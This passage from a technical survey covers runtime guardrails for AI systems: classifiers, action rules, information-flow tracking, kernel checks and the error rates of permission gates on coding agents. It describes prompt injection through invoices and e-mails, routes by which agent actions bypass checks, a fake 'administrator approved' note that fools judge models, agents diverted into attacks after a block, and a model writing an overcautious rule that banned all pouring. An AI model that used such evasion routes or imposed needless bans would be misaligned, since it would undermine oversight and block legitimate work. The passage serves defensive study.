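| Move away | 5 | 4 | Remove |
| Stand still | 4 | 4 | Allow |
| Move closer | 3 | 4 | Allow |

The unmarked states are a recovery region the computer found by working backwards. The shield then enforces the rule even when the robot has learned very little. Hobbs and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers were still working out how best to include a shield in training.

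### Guardrails in an operating system

A warehouse is much easier to model than an operating system, which has to run unfamiliar programs on many kinds of hardware. Saxena and colleagues argue that any such model would only approximate the real system, so developers would have to monitor the running system anyway. Their 2025 framework lets developers state properties for a learned policy and choose a response to each violation. The properties are of six kinds:

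| What the guardrail checks | Example of a violation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | Users start running a new mix of programs | Log the inputs or retrain the model |
| Small changes in input don't cause large changes in decisions | A network controller overreacts to noisy measurements | Retrain the model |
| Decisions are within legal limits | A model hands out more memory than is available | Go back to the old policy |
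| Decisions are good enough | A model chooses which data to keep close at hand, and does worse than random choice | Log the decisions or go back to the old policy |
| The benefit of the model exceeds the cost of running it | The model takes longer to decide than its decisions save | Go back to the old policy |
| Tasks get fair treatment | A task waits too long for the processor | Lower the priority of another task or stop it |

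The old policy is a practical fallback because it is usually still in the system and needs little information about past events to start working.

Their test on LinnOS, the model that predicts slow disks, was of the fourth kind. Unlike a Simplex decision module, the wrapper switched the model off only after too many wrong predictions. This is acceptable because a slow disk request does no lasting damage, but the same design would not protect a car approaching a wall.

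The test covered one model and one property. Saxena and colleagues warn that with several guardrails, one guardrail's response to a violation could cause a violation that triggers another. A malicious program might also try to trigger retraining repeatedly.

### Steering language-model agents towards recovery

Most guardrails around language models block an output or refuse a request. Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that this is the wrong response when inaction is dangerous. In one of their simulations, a language model steers a car that moves at a constant speed. If a guardrail only blocks a bad steering command, the car keeps moving and hits the obstacle in its path.

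Their guardrail, presented at a 2026 conference, adapts the safety filter to agents that observe the world through text. The developer defines a margin that measures how far the current situation is from failure. For the car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. For a shopping agent, it could be the user's bank balance minus the monthly cost of living.

The guardrail then estimates a safety value:

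V = the maximum, over all possible ways of acting, of the smallest margin the agent will ever reach

V is how close the agent will come to failure if, from now on, it does everything it can to avoid failure. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. For the earlier car, travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 60 metres away, V equals the spare distance h, 20 metres, because full braking stops the car that far short of the obstacle.

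Nobody can calculate V exactly for an agent on a shopping website, so the guardrail uses a small language model, trained by reinforcement learning, to estimate it. If the estimate for a proposed action is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guardrail substitutes the action it estimates to be safest. An agent about to exceed its budget at the checkout could remove an item from the basket instead of giving up.

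The researchers tested the guardrail on the steering task, on a shopping task with a budget, and on an assistant that advises a driver. It predicted failures more accurately than guardrails trained on labelled text and did better than blocking on safety and performance. One guardrail can also protect several language models without access to their internal workings.

All three settings were simulations, where the guardrail could learn from many failures during training. The mathematics guarantees safety only for the exact V. The guardrail uses an estimate of V, so it is better described as a well-trained fallback than as a verified one.

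### When the model or the sensors are wrong

All these wrappers depend on predictions, and a wrong prediction can invalidate the guarantee. In the braking example, the car had to hand over control 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s² instead of 5, a car that hands over at 50 metres hits the obstacle at almost 13 m/s (46 km/h), even though the decision module followed its rule.

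Engineers can guard against this by planning for a range of conditions. Hobbs and colleagues describe a stricter barrier condition with an extra term for disturbances, such as wind. The filter then allows a command only if it would be safe under every disturbance in the stated range. This reduces performance. If the designer assumes wet brakes all year round, the car has to hand over at 77 metres even on a dry road. The filter still fails in conditions outside the range, such as ice.

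Sensor errors do similar damage. If the sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres, the car on the dry road hands over too late and hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. Certified Control still needs accurate lidar readings, although it no longer depends on the software that interprets them. A language-model guardrail relies on a text description of the world, so if a shopping page leaves out the delivery charge, both the agent and its guardrail may underestimate the cost.

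A wrapper that checks its own sensors for missing signals or implausible values also needs a policy for when a check fails. With faulty navigation data, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers made it stop intervening if it detects a failure in a system it depends on, which leaves the pilot unprotected. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor warned in NOWnews against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

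## Checks around language models and AI agents

Unlike the wrapper around a car, which works with distances and speeds, the wrapper around a language model often has to assess what text means, which no instrument can measure. Developers therefore tend to combine checks that classify text, and are sometimes wrong, with checks that apply exact rules to an agent's proposed actions.

### One request and five checks

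Suppose an employee tells the payment assistant to pay the latest invoice from the stationer. The firm can check what happens at five points:

| Point | What the check inspects | Usual kinds of check | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The employee's request | Pattern, classifier, second model | Reject it, ask for a clearer request, send it to a person |
| Generation | Each word the model is about to write | Grammar or schema | Rule out words that would break the format |
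| Output | The finished reply or proposed action | Schema, classifier, second model | Ask the model again, repair the format, remove private details, block |
| Tool call | The tool, the details of the call and earlier actions | Formal rule | Allow, refuse, ask a person, stop the task |
| Tool result | The invoice, e-mail or web page that comes back | Pattern, classifier, record of origin | Remove text, pass on only certain fields, mark the data as untrusted |

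A pattern matches text of a certain form, such as a 16-digit card number. A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the type of each. A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, and a second language model can do the same job from written instructions. A formal rule is a condition that ordinary program code can evaluate exactly, such as the cap on payments.

The assistant goes through the later checks more than once. It calls a tool to fetch the invoice, reads the result, and then proposes a payment.

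The check on the tool's result guards against prompt injection, in which text in data such as an invoice acts as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. The check is easy to overlook because the invoice doesn't come from the user. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that could expose private data when a specially written e-mail arrived, even if the user clicked on nothing.

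### Scripted conversations

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip maker Nvidia, places a program between the user and the language model. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe how developers use it to write conversation flows in a language called Colang. A flow sets out what the assistant should do after a certain kind of message. For each message, the toolkit takes three steps:

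1. A language model sums up the message in a short standard phrase, such as "ask about an unpaid invoice". The toolkit helps by showing it similar examples from the developer.
2. If the phrase matches a flow, the toolkit takes the next step from that flow. Otherwise, the language model proposes one.
3. The language model writes a reply that carries out this step.

A developer can write a flow that answers every political question with a polite refusal. The toolkit follows the flow exactly, but only after the model has recognised the question as political. If the model misreads the question, the refusal is not guaranteed.

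Flows can also call separate checks. One uses a language model to judge whether a request is an attempt to get a forbidden answer, and a second uses one to judge whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. A third checks whether an answer follows from a source document. A fourth sends the model the same question several times and compares the answers. Invented facts tend to vary between answers, so this check can detect them, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

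Rebedea and colleagues tested these checks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. The model alone refused 93 per cent of harmful requests, and adding the checks on requests and replies raised this to almost 99 per cent. The checks also blocked 2 per cent of harmless requests. The check against source documents was right about 80 per cent of the time. On 20 questions with no right answer, comparing several answers raised the share the system handled properly from 65 to 95 per cent, but the sample is too small to say much. The three-step process roughly tripled the delay and cost of a reply.

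### Classifiers trained for the job

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless topics, and use it to generate training examples. The harmless topics show the classifier the boundary between what to block and what to allow. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), including them made the classifiers over 40 per cent more robust. In early experiments, adding topics that a previous version had wrongly blocked also reduced false alarms.

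The 2025 system refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to the computing cost. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes:

- **Judge the whole exchange.** The old system used one classifier for requests and another for replies, but a reply can look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request. The new classifier reads both and keeps checking while the model writes. It made the checks about 50 per cent more expensive.
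- **Check cheaply first.** A small classifier screens everything and sends about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. It can afford many false alarms, because an alarm leads only to a closer look. Together with newer models and other savings, this made the checks 5.4 times cheaper.
- **Reuse the model's own calculations.** A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns them into an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful.

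The probe calculates p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the language model has already computed a. During training, the researchers average the scores of neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't get a whole exchange flagged.

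The final system screens every exchange with a probe and sends suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. This takes less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run the large whole-exchange classifier on everything. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 5 in 10,000 exchanges (0.05 per cent) instead of 38. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most that share of traffic was flagged by mistake.

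Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the system, and none found an approach that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence, although it comes from the company that built the system and covers one narrow subject. Determined users can still make a guardrail like this less effective.

A classifier can also report more than "safe" or "unsafe". The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) names the policy that a request seems to break and gives its confidence. A developer can then block clear cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a larger classifier or a person.

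### What counts as medical advice?

Somebody still has to decide what the classifier should look for. Suppose an online pharmacy wants its assistant to answer questions about orders but not to give medical advice. Two simple rules would be to block any reply that mentions a medicine, or any that mentions a dose:

| Reply | Block if it mentions a medicine | Block if it mentions a dose | Is it medical advice? |
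|---|---|---|---|
| "Your ibuprofen has shipped." | Block | Allow | No |
| "Take two ibuprofen now." | Block | Block | Yes |
| "That chest pain is nothing to worry about." | Allow | Allow | Yes |
| "The packet says no more than six tablets a day." | Allow | Block | People will disagree |

Both rules miss the most dangerous reply. A trained classifier could catch it, but the pharmacy would have to decide how to label cases like the last one, and a more precise rule can't resolve disagreement about those labels.

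*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the general problem as translating human ideas into criteria that a program can evaluate. The paper's system, Grounded Observer, scores each proposed reply before the user receives it. In one example, replies should be empathetic when the user is frustrated. The system estimates the user's frustration and the reply's empathy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. When frustration is high, empathy should be at least 0.50.

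The developer also sets a tolerance. A reply that scores 0.47 is 0.03 below the required 0.50, so it passes if the tolerance is 0.05 but not if it is 0.01. A reply that scores 0.21 fails in both cases. When a reply fails, the system tells the model what was wrong and asks for another, or uses one that the developers wrote in advance. The comparison is exact, but the guardrail's reliability depends on how well the score measures empathy and on the choice of 0.50, which is a judgement.

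It can be easier to define what a reply should avoid than what it should contain. Ramnauth and colleagues used this method to get a model to make small talk. Good small talk is hard to define, but it clearly doesn't include long answers, piles of facts or unwanted advice. Models told to chat casually still drifted towards giving information and help as the conversation went on. The researchers' system included an observer that checked for these faults throughout and kept the conversation closer to small talk. They later used the system in robots that helped autistic adults practise conversation at home. They don't claim it guarantees good behaviour.

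The pharmacy could also limit the assistant to choosing from prepared messages about orders. The system then wouldn't have to decide at run time what counts as medical advice, but customers would lose the flexibility of a language model.

### Restricting what the model can write

The format of a language model's output is much easier to enforce than its meaning. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible token a probability, and the program that runs the model picks one. Before each pick, grammar-restricted decoding removes every token that would break the required format.

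Suppose the next word in a payment request must be a supplier's name. The model gives "Acme" a probability of 0.5, "Smith" 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.2, but only Acme and Smith are suppliers. The program removes "Sorry" and rescales the rest, so Acme gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and Smith gets 0.375. The model can't name anyone else, even if the text of an invoice leads it to give another name a high probability.

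Ramnauth and colleagues point to Outlines, a software library that turns schemas and patterns into restrictions of this kind and guarantees that the output has a valid form. The model can still choose the wrong supplier or write the wrong amount. A poorly designed grammar can even cause errors. In the example, the model may have been about to explain that it couldn't find the invoice, and the grammar forced it to name a supplier instead. The format should therefore include a way to decline.

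### Rules for actions

Once the assistant's proposal is in a fixed format, a program can apply exact rules to it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Here is a rule for the payment assistant, adapted from their example of a money transfer:

```
rule @new_supplier
trigger
    MakePayment
check
    !is_approved_supplier
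enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the assistant proposes a payment, AgentSpec pauses it and evaluates the check. The exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient isn't an approved supplier, AgentSpec asks an employee whether to go ahead. If the employee says no, the task ends without the payment.

The firm has to write `is_approved_supplier` itself, as a short Python function. The function should compare the bank account in the proposed payment with a list that the assistant can't edit. Comparing names would be less safe, since two people can have the same name.

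A rule can also stop the task, carry out a prepared action, or tell the model what it did wrong and let it try again. A rule takes effect only when all its conditions hold, so a firm that wants approval for new suppliers and also for any payment above $500 needs two rules.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent:

- They gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, and it tried to run a program for 422 of them. In 58 of these cases, the program turned out not to contain the fault that the request asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.
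- In a simulated home, a robot agent carried out up to 79 per cent of the tasks in each of ten hazardous categories. With the rules, it carried out none. Its success on harmless tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.
- In eight scenarios in which a self-driving system had broken traffic laws or failed to finish its journey, the rules corrected its behaviour every time.

Evaluating the conditions added less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent took about 25 seconds per task. When a person has to be asked, the delay also depends on how long they take to answer.

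The researchers wrote the rules with these dangers in mind, so the results don't show how well AgentSpec handles unexpected dangers. They also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules. These caught 87 per cent of the risky code, but o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

### Tracking where data came from

An approved supplier and a valid amount don't show that anyone at the firm wanted the payment. Information-flow control therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this:

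1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no invoices, e-mails or web pages. It writes a short program that sets out every step.
2. Another model reads the untrusted documents and extracts particular values, such as an amount. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and any value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
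4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's rules.

Text hidden in an invoice can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. It can still change a value, and the labels are there to catch that. *CaMeLoT* gives a rule for payments:

always (send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted))

A value is tainted if it may have come from an untrusted source. Blocking every tainted value is very safe, but it would be useless for the invoice firm, because every amount it pays comes from an outside document. The firm could instead take the bank account from its own supplier list and let the amount come from the invoice, subject to the cap. A false invoice could then change how much an approved supplier receives, but not who receives the money.

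Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. It completed 49, including only 6 of the 16 banking tasks. The test included no attacks, but CaMeL still blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks. In another 22, the model's plan didn't do what the user had asked. A better model would probably make fewer planning mistakes, but the blocks come from the rules.

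A sandbox restricts which systems a program can reach, so one that permits e-mail will let through an e-mail full of private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL's labels add a check on where the data came from, so CaMeL can block that e-mail.

*CaMeLoT* adds a check on the whole plan before any step runs, so it can enforce some rules that a gate can't, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Because the agent has to write its plan in advance, a tool can examine every path through it and reject the plan if any path makes a payment without later recording a confirmation. The tool then sends the faulty path to the planning model and prompts it for a new plan.

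In a test with seven faulty plans for handling a security alert, *CaMeLoT* caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had deliberately chosen faults that CaMeL's rules can't express. *CaMeLoT* could fully reproduce the security side of 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules. Checking the plan can't replace checks at run time, because some facts, such as who will have access to a file, aren't known in advance.

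An AI agent can leak private data without any attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that moves a meeting because it clashes with a medical appointment, then mentions the appointment in an e-mail to a colleague. The researchers propose that every tool should label its data as private or public and its results as trustworthy or not. Rules can then block some flows of data, require others, allow others without asking, and have the user confirm the rest.

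The researchers checked this design in a mathematical model of the calendar assistant. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data. With the rules, it found no such sequence up to a set length, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. They haven't tested the design on a working agent. The design also fails if a tool labels its data wrongly.

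### Several monitors on one agent

Different rules may need different monitors. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system that lets monitors written in different ways control the same agent. It converts everything the agent does into standard events, gives each monitor only the information it needs, and translates each monitor's verdict into one of a common set, such as "permit" or "reject". In the main test, a single rejection blocks an action.

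The test used a scripted agent that responds to computer faults. One monitor used temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. It allowed a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six steps and the agent had saved a backup within the last three. The other monitor was ordinary code that checked where the agent sent its reports and whether they contained a secret key. The agent made 34 requests, six of them unsafe:

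| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal logic only | 2 | 0 |
| Report check only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ferrando chose the requests to show that both monitors are necessary, so the figures don't predict how often such a system would fail in practice. The delay was again small. A tool call took 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.2 with eight, although these monitors did no real work.

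The experiments also showed that a monitor can fail if it is set up without information that its rule depends on. When Ferrando removed the labels that showed which incident each event belonged to, the agent could use the approval for one incident to send a report about another.

The other mistake is to confuse an attempt with a completed action. If the payment gate counted refused payments, the $300 toner invoice would have taken the stationer's total to $1,100, and the gate would have refused every later payment to the stationer even though only $800 had been paid. A gate should count only completed actions, and a separate log can record the agent's attempts.

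### Actions that never reach a check

All these designs assume that the agent's actions pass through the check. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) tested that assumption in *guardscope*. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls, and worked out which routes each arrangement covers.

To test their analysis, they ran a fixed script of 15 actions through real agent software, without a language model, so that every run was the same. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles files, programs and network connections. They compared this record with the control's own log to see which actions the control had checked. The products they tested included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and ActPlane, which works inside the kernel.

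| Position of the check | Routes it should always cover, out of 15 | What it can inspect | Actions checked in the test, out of 15 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The content of each request | Only calls to remote tools |
| Inside the agent software | 5 | The tool and the details of the call | 7, all of them tool calls |
| In the kernel | 13 | File names and network addresses, but not the purpose of an action | 7, none of them tool calls |

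Five of the 15 routes bypass every arrangement of checks outside the kernel. They include files that a tool's own code changes directly, programs that keep running after a tool call has ended, and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. Using a gateway together with a check inside the agent software doesn't close these gaps.

A kernel check should cover almost everything, but ActPlane's covered only seven of the 15 actions because it doesn't monitor every kind of event. The check inside the agent software covered seven others, so the two together would have covered 14. But the kernel check has no information about why a program is opening a file, so it can't apply a rule about invoices.

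The script used only four of the 15 routes, and the figures for the other 11 come from analysis. An action also counts as checked even if the control made the wrong decision about it. Even so, the gaps matter for the designs in this section because Toyoda and colleagues place NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and CaMeL among the checks inside the agent software.

The payment cap avoids the problem because only the gate can reach the bank account, so even a background program or a scheduled job has to go through the gate to pay anyone. If a firm can protect the money or data itself this way, it doesn't have to find every route an agent might take to it.

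## When the checker itself makes mistakes

Unlike the payment cap, a check that depends on judgement can give the wrong result. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops.

### Trading misses for false blocks

Most monitors of this kind give each action a score, and the wrapper blocks every action that reaches a threshold. A lower threshold stops more of the harmful actions and more of the harmless ones. Suppose a monitor sorts everything a firm's AI assistant proposes into three bands:

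| Score | Share of harmful actions | Share of harmless actions | First share divided by second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 95% | 2% | 47.5 |
| Medium | 4% | 18% | 0.22 |
| Low | 1% | 80% | 0.01 |

If the firm blocks only the high band, it has a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-block rate of 2 per cent. If it also blocks the medium band, the miss rate falls to 1 per cent and the false-block rate rises to 20 per cent. Blocking the high band and a random half of the medium band gives rates of 3 and 11 per cent. The best available combinations of the two rates form a trade-off curve that runs from blocking nothing to blocking everything.

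The last column shows why the firm can't get below this curve. In the high band, blocking catches 47.5 percentage points of harm for each point of false blocks. In the medium band, it catches less than a quarter of a point. A rule that let some high scores through and blocked medium ones instead would catch less harm for the same rate of false blocks. The best rule therefore blocks the band with the highest ratio first and works down until it reaches the miss rate the firm wants. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published this result in 1933, and Ray applies it to gates. A wrapper that has only the scores can't beat the curve, however it processes them.

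Better information can lower the curve. If the firm also checks whether a recipient is on its supplier list, it may be able to tell the harmful actions in the medium band from the harmless ones. More information never makes the best possible rule worse, but a real monitor may fail to use it. Ray took 123 tool calls from the AgentDojo tests and showed each to a judge (a language model acting as the monitor) in two versions. In one, the instruction behind the call came from the user. In the other, it came from untrusted data, so nobody had authorised the call. The call was identical in both, so a judge without the context could only guess. With the context, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest,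 and one with half a billion gave equal scores in every pair.

Extra information can make a monitor worse. Auto mode is a wrapper that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the user doesn't have to. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions when it also received the explanations and tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent fewer chances to make a bad action sound reasonable.

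### When harm is rare

A monitor with low error rates can still be wrong in most of its blocks. Say the firm's assistant takes 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and the gate blocks only the high band:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 blocks, or about 1 in 22, stop a harmful action. There are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so the checker blocks far more harmless actions than harmful ones, even though it blocks only 2 per cent of the harmless ones and 95 per cent of the harmful ones. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

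Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this gate. It makes the right decision 98 per cent of the time, but a gate that allowed everything would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and stop no harm.

Whether the firm should accept 21 false blocks for each real catch depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If an employee spends a minute on every block, the reviews take 35 hours a day. Blocking the high band is worthwhile if a harmful action costs the firm more than 21 times as much as a false block. Blocking the medium band too would catch four more harmful actions and stop almost 18,000 more harmless ones, so that is worthwhile only if a harmful action costs more than about 4,500 times as much as a false block.

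### Misses add up over a task

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, or episode, and a single miss can be enough to cause harm. Under some simplifying assumptions, Ray gives the chance of at least one miss as:

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

- q is the chance that a proposed action is harmful.
- β is the miss rate.
- H is the number of actions in the episode.

The product qβ is the chance that an action is harmful and gets through, so the chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − qβ for a single action and (1 − qβ)^H across all H actions.

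If 1 per cent of an agent's proposed actions are harmful (q = 0.01) and the checker misses 10 per cent of those (β = 0.1), the chance of a miss on any one action is qβ = 0.001. Over 100 actions (H = 100), the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. Over 1,000 actions, it rises to 63 per cent. If an attacker controls the agent and every proposal is harmful (q = 1), the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts is 88 per cent.

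The formula holds only if each action has the same chance of being harmful whatever came before, the monitor's mistakes are independent of one another, and a block doesn't affect later proposals. Real monitors tend to have blind spots, which break the second condition. If a monitor either always misses a particular harmful command or always catches it, an agent that repeats the command 20 times gets it through every time or not at all. The chance of at least one miss is then 10 per cent rather than 88, but a miss does more damage because all 20 attempts succeed.

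Even if the misses aren't independent, the chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances for each action. In the first example, this cruder limit is 100 × 0.001, or 10 per cent, which is close to the formula's answer.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The firm may want to guarantee that its monitor misses at most 5 per cent of harmful actions. A method called conformal calibration can provide this without any assumption about how good the monitor is:

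1. Collect n actions that are known to be harmful, and have the monitor score them.
2. Multiply n + 1 by the target miss rate and round down to a whole number, k.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores, and block every action that scores at least that much.

With 19 examples and a target of 5 per cent, k is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The next harmful action gets through only if it scores lower than all of them. If it is the same kind of action as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring lowest is 1 in 20. This is an average over all the sets of examples the firm might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a higher miss rate.

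With 18 examples, 19 × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to zero. No score can then serve as the threshold, so the gate can meet the guarantee only by blocking everything, which makes it useless.

This happened in Ray's main test of judges, in which 23 of them rated 132 short texts from AgentDojo for risk, from 0 to 100. The texts were 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals. Ray calibrated on half the data at a time, which left only 17 or 18 attackers' goals. With so few examples, a 5 per cent target forced all 23 judges to block everything, and it would have forced an excellent judge to do the same.

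The looser targets are more informative about the judges. At the 10 per cent target, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 missed 1 per cent of the attackers' goals but blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary requests. At 20 per cent, it missed about 14 per cent of the goals, but the sample was too small to rule out a true rate as high as 26 per cent. No judge was clearly better than Gemma 2, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The judges had only the text of each request, so a monitor that also had the record of the agent's earlier steps might do better.

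A guarantee for a whole episode needs far more data if it is built from limits on individual actions. By the addition rule, a 5 per cent limit over 100 actions means a limit of 0.05 per cent per action, which takes at least 1,999 harmful examples to calibrate. The firm can instead calibrate on complete episodes, giving each the score of its lowest-scoring harmful action. Then 19 episodes are enough, provided that future episodes resemble them.

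Both versions depend on resemblance. Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta, missed 15 per cent of the violations in Ray's set of 60 tool calls, but 46 per cent of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10 per cent on both.

An attacker can also deliberately make harmful actions look different from the examples. Ray added to the 35 attackers' goals a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved them, and kept the threshold at 50 out of 100. Of the 11 judges he tested, 8 had clearly higher miss rates, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2's rose from 23 to 80 per cent. Two Claude models missed fewer, although that may be chance.

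If an attack can raise the miss rate by η per action, a guarantee of δ for an episode of H actions weakens to δ + Hη. With δ = 0.05 and H = 100, an increase of one percentage point per action raises the bound to 1.05, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed 1.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

An agent usually tries something else after a refusal. Logs from unguarded runs contain no refusals, so they can't show what the agent would try next. Ray proves this by describing two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a block, the first stops and the second may propose a new violation. No analysis of the unguarded logs can tell them apart, but the second needs much more blocking than the first to stay safe.

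He also gives a small example with numbers. The agent makes one proposal, and a second if the gate blocks the first:

| Score of first proposal | How often | Chance that it is harmful | Chance that the next is harmful, after a block |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 20% | 2% |

If the gate blocks high scores and allows low ones, we would predict from the unguarded logs that harm will get through in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent of episodes. But every blocked proposal leads to another, which always gets a low score, so the gate allows it. These second proposals are harmful 60 per cent of the time, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent. The real figure is therefore 36 per cent, three times the prediction.

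A gate that records what it has just blocked can apply a stricter standard to the next proposal. In this example, the best gate of this kind keeps harm below 5 per cent while blocking an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with fixed thresholds.

Ray then put gates around a working agent, a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. It did banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers' instructions waited in the data it read. He ran 949 episodes with each of two gates and 949 with none:

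| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Strict (3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 50) | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Light (7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 70) | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The light gate's smaller reduction could be due to chance. In the 560 office episodes, no attack succeeded, even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85 per cent of the calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

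Ray reran 389 episodes, matching each guarded run with an unguarded one. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the unguarded run and 5 only in the guarded one. With the light gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. He concludes that blocking one action can divert an agent into an attack that would otherwise have failed. This is plausible, but some of these cases may be noise, since the number of successful attacks without a gate also changed, from 45 in the original run to 38 in the rerun.

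Gemma 2's results are a reason to test a gate in the system it will protect. The model was among the better judges of isolated requests. As a gate on the banking tasks, it blocked up to 35 per cent of calls, yet successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of completed tasks fell from 41 to 33 per cent. A current agent would complete far more tasks and respond differently to refusals, so the exact figures won't apply to it.

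Some deployed systems let the agent try again after a block. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives Claude Code the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it escalates to the user. Anthropic notes that a false block therefore usually leads to one retry rather than the loss of the whole session. OpenAI has a similar wrapper, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals.

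### Error rates of coding-agent gates

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for these two wrappers, and outside researchers have tested auto mode too. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave it tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds newer tests from the months before August. The results depend heavily on which actions the testers chose:

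| Wrapper and date | Source | Actions measured | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents | | 0.4% |
| | | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | |
| | | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode, April 2026 | Ji and colleagues | 253 actions with unclear permission | 81% | |
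| | | The 160 of these that the classifier checked | 70% | 32% |
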